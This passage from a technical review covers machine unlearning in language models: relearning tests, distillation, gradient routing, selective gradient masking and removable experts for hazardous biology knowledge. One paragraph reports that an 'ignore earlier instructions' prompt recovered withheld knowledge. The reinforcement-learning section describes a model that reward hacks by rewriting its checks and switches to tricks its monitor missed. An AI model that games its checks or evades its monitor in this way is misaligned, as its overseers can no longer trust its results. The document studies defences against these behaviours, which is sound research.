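−Σ (Pᵢ − αHᵢ) log pᵢ,

and its minimum is exactly (P − αH)/(1−α). This requires knowing α, and the arithmetic says nothing about which weights in the network will change. But it helps explain why gradient ascent on equal amounts of harmful and benign text did so much damage in Kale and Harris's experiments.

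The other two objectives don't aim for G. A model that had never read about a poison would still write fluent sentences about it, with wrong or vague details, rather than give every token the same probability or have random activations. The unusual responses these objectives produce could reveal which subjects the developer tried to remove.

### The relearning test

To test durability, Lee and colleagues fine-tune the treated model on the forget set at several learning rates and report the fastest recovery, since an attacker would choose the best setting. Their baseline, which they call an oracle, is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted content.

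They first tested the case where unlearning works perfectly on the outputs. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. They trained an oracle, the same kind of model, on only the English. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They did the same with a new model that started from random weights.

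All three models now had nearly the same output distribution. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. They saw the same pattern when the forget set was multiplication and division and the retain set was addition and subtraction. Subtracting H from a model's output distribution can therefore leave much of what it learned from H in the network, even when its outputs match G almost perfectly.

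A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of an unwanted answer is a × b. Setting a to zero reduces the strength to zero, whatever b is. If b is still 1, a training step of size η raises both a and the strength by η. If b is 0.01, the same step raises a by only 0.01η and the strength by 0.0001η. The two networks give identical outputs before the step, but the first relearns the answer 10,000 times faster at the start.

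Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. The part of the training gradient that lies in directions relevant to an ability limits how much of that ability a model can regain in one small training step, and ordinary unlearning doesn't control that part. Their method briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden text to see which internal units become more active. It then pushes those units in the original model into a range where their output hardly responds to small changes, so they pass on very little gradient.

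They tested this on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using the standard multiple-choice questions on biological threats, where guessing would score 25 percent. The attacker trained each model on documents that the defender had not used. After 125 updates, the untreated model scored 65.4 percent, eight existing unlearning methods scored between 34.8 and 40.0 percent, and the new method scored 34.1 percent.

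All the methods look fairly durable here, but the attack lasted only 150 updates of 16 examples each, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps. The new method leads by only 0.7 points, and one existing method did slightly better early in the attack.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, which can turn a temporary restriction into a lasting change in the weights. *DUET* (2026) used a prompt prefix to make a model withhold information about Harry Potter, then trained a student to behave the same way without the prefix. When the user told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the prefixed model's score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the untreated model's 40.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is evidence that the removal was complete, but only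 under one simple attack, and it doesn't show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

Lee and colleagues used distillation to make unlearning more durable. They applied each of the three unlearning methods to a model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The student relearned the forget set much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

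The two-weight example explains why. Unlearning may suppress an ability but leave most of the structure behind it intact, so further training can quickly restore the ability. A new student starts with random weights, which contain none of that structure. It learns only from the teacher's outputs on general text, which no longer display the ability. Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass the ability on, because it depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, and here they don't.

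Distillation also passes on the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher trained with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning had 62 percent accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the teacher trained by maximizing entropy. The student distilled from the first teacher was less resistant to relearning than the student distilled from the second, though still more resistant than its own teacher.

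Training a new student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged student starts with the weights

θ′ = (1−r)θ + rsN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, s sets the size of the noise and r sets the amount of damage. If r is 0, the student is a copy of the teacher. If r and s are both 1, it is a completely new model. More damage made relearning slower but required more distillation to restore the wanted abilities. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires the developer to sort all of it.

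The results were weaker for dangerous knowledge in a model that someone else had trained. With r at 0.25 and no added noise, the method slowed relearning of biological and cyberattack knowledge in Google's Gemma 2 2B. But it lowered the score on the 57-subject exam by an average of 4.88 percent, and some other methods balanced ability and durability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's pretraining did. They expect a developer with the original data and more compute could do better.

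## Training a model so that a component can be removed

Editing a finished model is hard mainly because ordinary training can store H in any of the weights, alongside everything else. A developer who controls the training can instead reserve a small part of the network, steer what the model learns from unwanted text into it, and delete that part afterwards. If this works, H and G depend on separate sets of weights.

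### Steering the updates

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) proposed blocking parts of the gradient so that each text adjusts only some of the weights. They added spare neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories, directing what it learned from stories about trees and forests into those neurons. Then they deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the rest. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of what the model could learn from forest stories than filtering out the labelled ones, but it also made the model worse at all other stories.

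The damage was greater in a model with 700 million weights, where the team routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved part raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 on virology. The loss rose more on virology only after the team had repaired the model and retrained it on two virology examples, when the increases were 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on web text. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, a reader objected that retraining on two examples was much weaker than the repair. The team repeated the test with the same data for both the repair and the retraining, and still found a gap of about 0.1.

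Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed from this method, does less damage. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia:

1. In every layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. The other weights form the retained part.
2. Sort the articles into biology, a group that is confidently not biology, and an unlabelled group.
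3. On a biology article, run the whole network and compute the full gradient, then set the adjustments to the retained weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
4. On an article that is confidently not biology, switch the reserved weights off. The retained weights learn to predict the text without them.
5. On an unlabelled article, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

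Only a tenth of the non-biology text went through step 4, and the rest counted as unlabelled.

This method differs from the earlier one mainly in step 3. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the activations, on its way back through the network, which also distorted the adjustments to other weights. They treated only some layers, and even there some of the retained weights could still learn from unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues compute the whole gradient, then discard the adjustments they don't want. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the earlier method ended up about where a model trained with biology filtered out had been after a fifth of its training.

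### Comparison with filtering

The table shows the compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, as a share of the compute used in its full training. The narrow filter deletes biology articles, and the broad one also deletes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
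| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100 percent on general knowledge because they used the same amount of computing on fewer subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and preserved the neighbouring subjects better than the broad filter. But the narrow filter preserved them much better than either, so the choice depends on how much medical knowledge a developer would give up to reduce the remaining biology from 5 percent to 1. The 1 percent figure is approximate because it lies slightly below the range of models that Shilov and colleagues used to fit the curve.

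The method has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. In a second experiment, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted part, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the treated model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the retained weights, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns from everything the filter misses. Larger models had less leakage, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

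With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish at least as well and did less harm to English. The missing labels were also a random sample, while a real classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like its training examples. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect, because its labels came from an existing classifier and many articles on other subjects contain some biology.

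To test durability, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the treated Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text. It took 13 million biology tokens for a model treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning after training to predict biology as well as the untreated model. It took 85 million for the model trained with the narrow filter, and 92 million for those trained with the broad filter or selective gradient masking. The masked model's durability could be partly due to its being slightly worse in general. Compared with less fully trained filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, it was about as durable as the one with the narrow filter. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably easy to recover.

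### Why unlabelled text might end up in the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues suggest that the network stores unlabelled biology in the reserved weights too, even though nothing in step 5 forces it to. They call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds features for the subject in the reserved weights. These features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda based on this work, treats absorption as one of the main things to understand, because it would let a developer steer learning with few labels.

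A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let f be the reserved part's contribution to a correct prediction and r the retained part's, so the remaining error is 1 − f − r. Every biology example raises f in proportion to the error, but only unlabelled examples raise r. If a fifth of the examples are unlabelled, r grows a fifth as fast as f, and learning stops when f reaches 5/6 and r reaches 1/6. Under filtering, the same unlabelled examples would eventually bring r to 1, because no other part of the network reduces the error.

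The reserved part may also take a larger share of each update. In the earlier network with two weights, a × b, a small training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b². If both weights are 0.5 in the reserved part and 0.01 in the retained part, the reserved part gains 2,500 times as much from the same example. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the name absorption for this second effect and call the first inoculation.

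Two results fit the general idea. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. They also tested DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own module and runs only that module on the subject's text. The module for forest stories did not run on unlabelled forest stories, so it could not reduce the model's error on them. Deleting the module removed none of the model's ability to predict forest stories unless every forest story was labelled.

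Shilov and colleagues measured the unmasked gradients from Spanish and English text in a model trained with complete labels. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish mainly changed the reserved part and English the retained part. However, the retained weights received only slightly weaker updates from Spanish than from English. This is hard to explain given how little leakage there was, unless the direction of an update matters as well as its size. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of gradients in their own small experiments and describe their evidence for absorption as weak. There is therefore better evidence that missed examples do less harm than there is for why they do.

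### Skills that both parts need

A model can also learn grammar and reasoning from a biology article, but under step 3 the retained weights learn neither from it. The loss is small when biology is 3.7 percent of the text, but it would be greater for a larger or more varied H. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested this kind of strict separation on repeated passages that a model memorizes. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Deleting the reserved neurons also made it worse, and the damage grew as training went on, because the other neurons had come to rely on them. Step 4 of selective gradient masking is meant to prevent this damage.

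Ghosal and colleagues' solution lets every passage train a shared set of neurons. In their small experiments, 70 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers were shared, and the other 30 percent formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each passage had an identifier that switched on the same 30 percent of that pool every time the passage appeared. The shared neurons accumulate what many passages have in common. Training on other text between repetitions overwrites a passage's exact wording in the shared neurons, but the wording survives in that passage's sinks, which are mostly switched off during that training.

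The experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. After the sinks were removed, the models predicted new text about as well as ordinary models did, and the difference in loss between repeated and new passages shrank by at least half but did not disappear. The method depends on recognizing repeated passages. It tolerated wrong identifiers in 10 percent of cases but isolated much less of the memorized text at 50 percent. It therefore suits a document that a developer wants the model to learn from without reciting, rather than a dangerous fact that appears in many documents in different words.

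In *Beyond Data Filtering*, strict separation limited what the model learned about biology even before its reserved part was deleted. The full model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model 15 percent of the way through training, which matters to a developer who wants to offer the full version to vetted researchers. Letting biology articles change some of the shared weights raised that figure to 70 percent, but it also raised the figure after deletion from 1 percent to 12 percent.

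*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) made a similar compromise in a model with 800 million weights. The model has a shared core and four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on each subject always trained that subject's module and trained the core half of the time. One training run produced versions that closely matched five separately filtered models, and the modules could be switched on in any combination.

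With complete labels, a simpler method did the same by training a small add-on for each subject on top of a filtered model. Routing clearly did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The routed model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. A good part of that 60 percent may be general skill at predicting text, which no filter removes. Routing matched filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but Roland and colleagues measured only the loss on text. They did not test whether later instruction tuning would blur the separation, and they expect that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily.

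### Removable experts in an existing model

All these methods require training from scratch, but in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. The experts in such a model are small subnetworks inside a layer, and the layer adds up the outputs of those that a router selects for each token. No expert has its own probability distribution over text, so the model is not a mixture distribution, despite its name, and deleting an expert does not subtract a term from P.

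In each layer, Jin and colleagues found the eight experts that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text. They added copies of these as new experts and weakened the originals. During further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts and the router. On general text, they switched off the new experts and kept training the original ones. Penalties pushed the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere. They then deleted the new experts and applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning to the remaining model.

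The table gives results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights. Guessing would score 25 percent on the threat questions. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences.

| Treatment | Threat questions | Threat questions after fine-tuning | 57-subject exam before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | – | 78.6% |
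| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4% | 63.0% | 77.2% |
| Deletion and cleanup, experts put back during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 77.2% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's margin over random guessing. The experts did hold something specific, since deleting the same number of random experts in another of the models barely changed the score. But most of the knowledge stayed in the rest of the network, and the cleanup suppressed it without making it hard to recover. Fine-tuning brought the score back to 63.0 percent, almost exactly its level after deletion alone. The same happened in a second model, while a third model stayed well below that level.

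Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, in which the developer fine-tunes the model with the removable experts in place and deletes them before release. What the model learns about biology during fine-tuning then goes mostly into those experts. This protects a developer's own later training, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the experts. The 63.0 percent figure is more relevant to that person's fine-tuning. It came from fine-tuning on text without any biology, so deliberate retraining on biology could well recover more.

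The removal was also less selective than it appears from the overall exam score. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of the exam but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the decline in the three models.

### Unintended behaviour in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend. A filter is less useful here than in pretraining, because the model writes its own training examples and can drift towards whatever the filter misses. Ward and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic puzzles and had it return both a solution and the program that checks the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the check, or changing the puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the first trick. When the team penalized detected cheating, the model stopped using that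 trick and deleted the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts.

They then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to route learning to particular weights. They added two groups of new weights to the frozen model. Flagged attempts changed only the removable group, and other attempts changed both. They also trained the model without the removable group on separate programming exercises that gave no opportunity to cheat. Before they deleted the removable group, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of its attempts. Afterwards it almost never did, and its solve rate when cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. Without routing, it still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

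The tricks that the monitor would have missed never became common in this experiment, probably because the model was already earning its reward with the first trick. The result therefore provides little evidence about absorption. Ward and colleagues ran a more informative test with a fixed dataset. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of programming tasks, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating records. When prompted to cheat, the treated model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the untreated model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30 percent.

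A method that recovers G should match a perfect filter, so beating one is odd. The retained weights may have learned to counteract the removable ones during training, and would then overcorrect once those were gone. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar dependence between separately trained neurons. Ward and colleagues also point out that a model that won't cheat when told to is not following instructions. The test used one training run per method, and without the prompt, models trained with most methods cheated too rarely to compare. Routing can also fail in reinforcement learning if the model cheats so consistently that it never produces an honest attempt to learn from.

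### What this implies for ordinary models

These experiments show that a network can keep much of H apart from G when training forces it to, but not that it does so by itself, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In the discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers said the team had tried several ways of applying the method to already trained models and none had worked. Jin and colleagues had more success with a more elaborate procedure, but two thirds of the hazardous ability remained outside the experts they deleted.

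Ghosal and colleagues studied ordinary training. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each in the training data, then tried to remove the memorized text by deleting the neurons that seemed responsible. This damaged the model's general ability more when the memorized text was natural stories than when it was random tokens, which fits the earlier contrast between dual-use knowledge and backdoors, which have strange triggers. They also proved that, for a simple two-layer network, ordinary training does not reach a solution that stores memorized text separately, even when one exists.

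In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold a given fact, so it is difficult to tell whether an unlearning method changed the right ones. *LACUNA* (2026) provides models in which those weights are known. It continues training existing models on personal profiles split into six groups, and lets each group change only its own set of weights. Three groups are meant to be forgotten and three kept, so a researcher can check whether a method changes the weights that hold the first three and leaves the others alone. A method that passes could still fail on an ordinary model, where a fact may not have its own set of weights.
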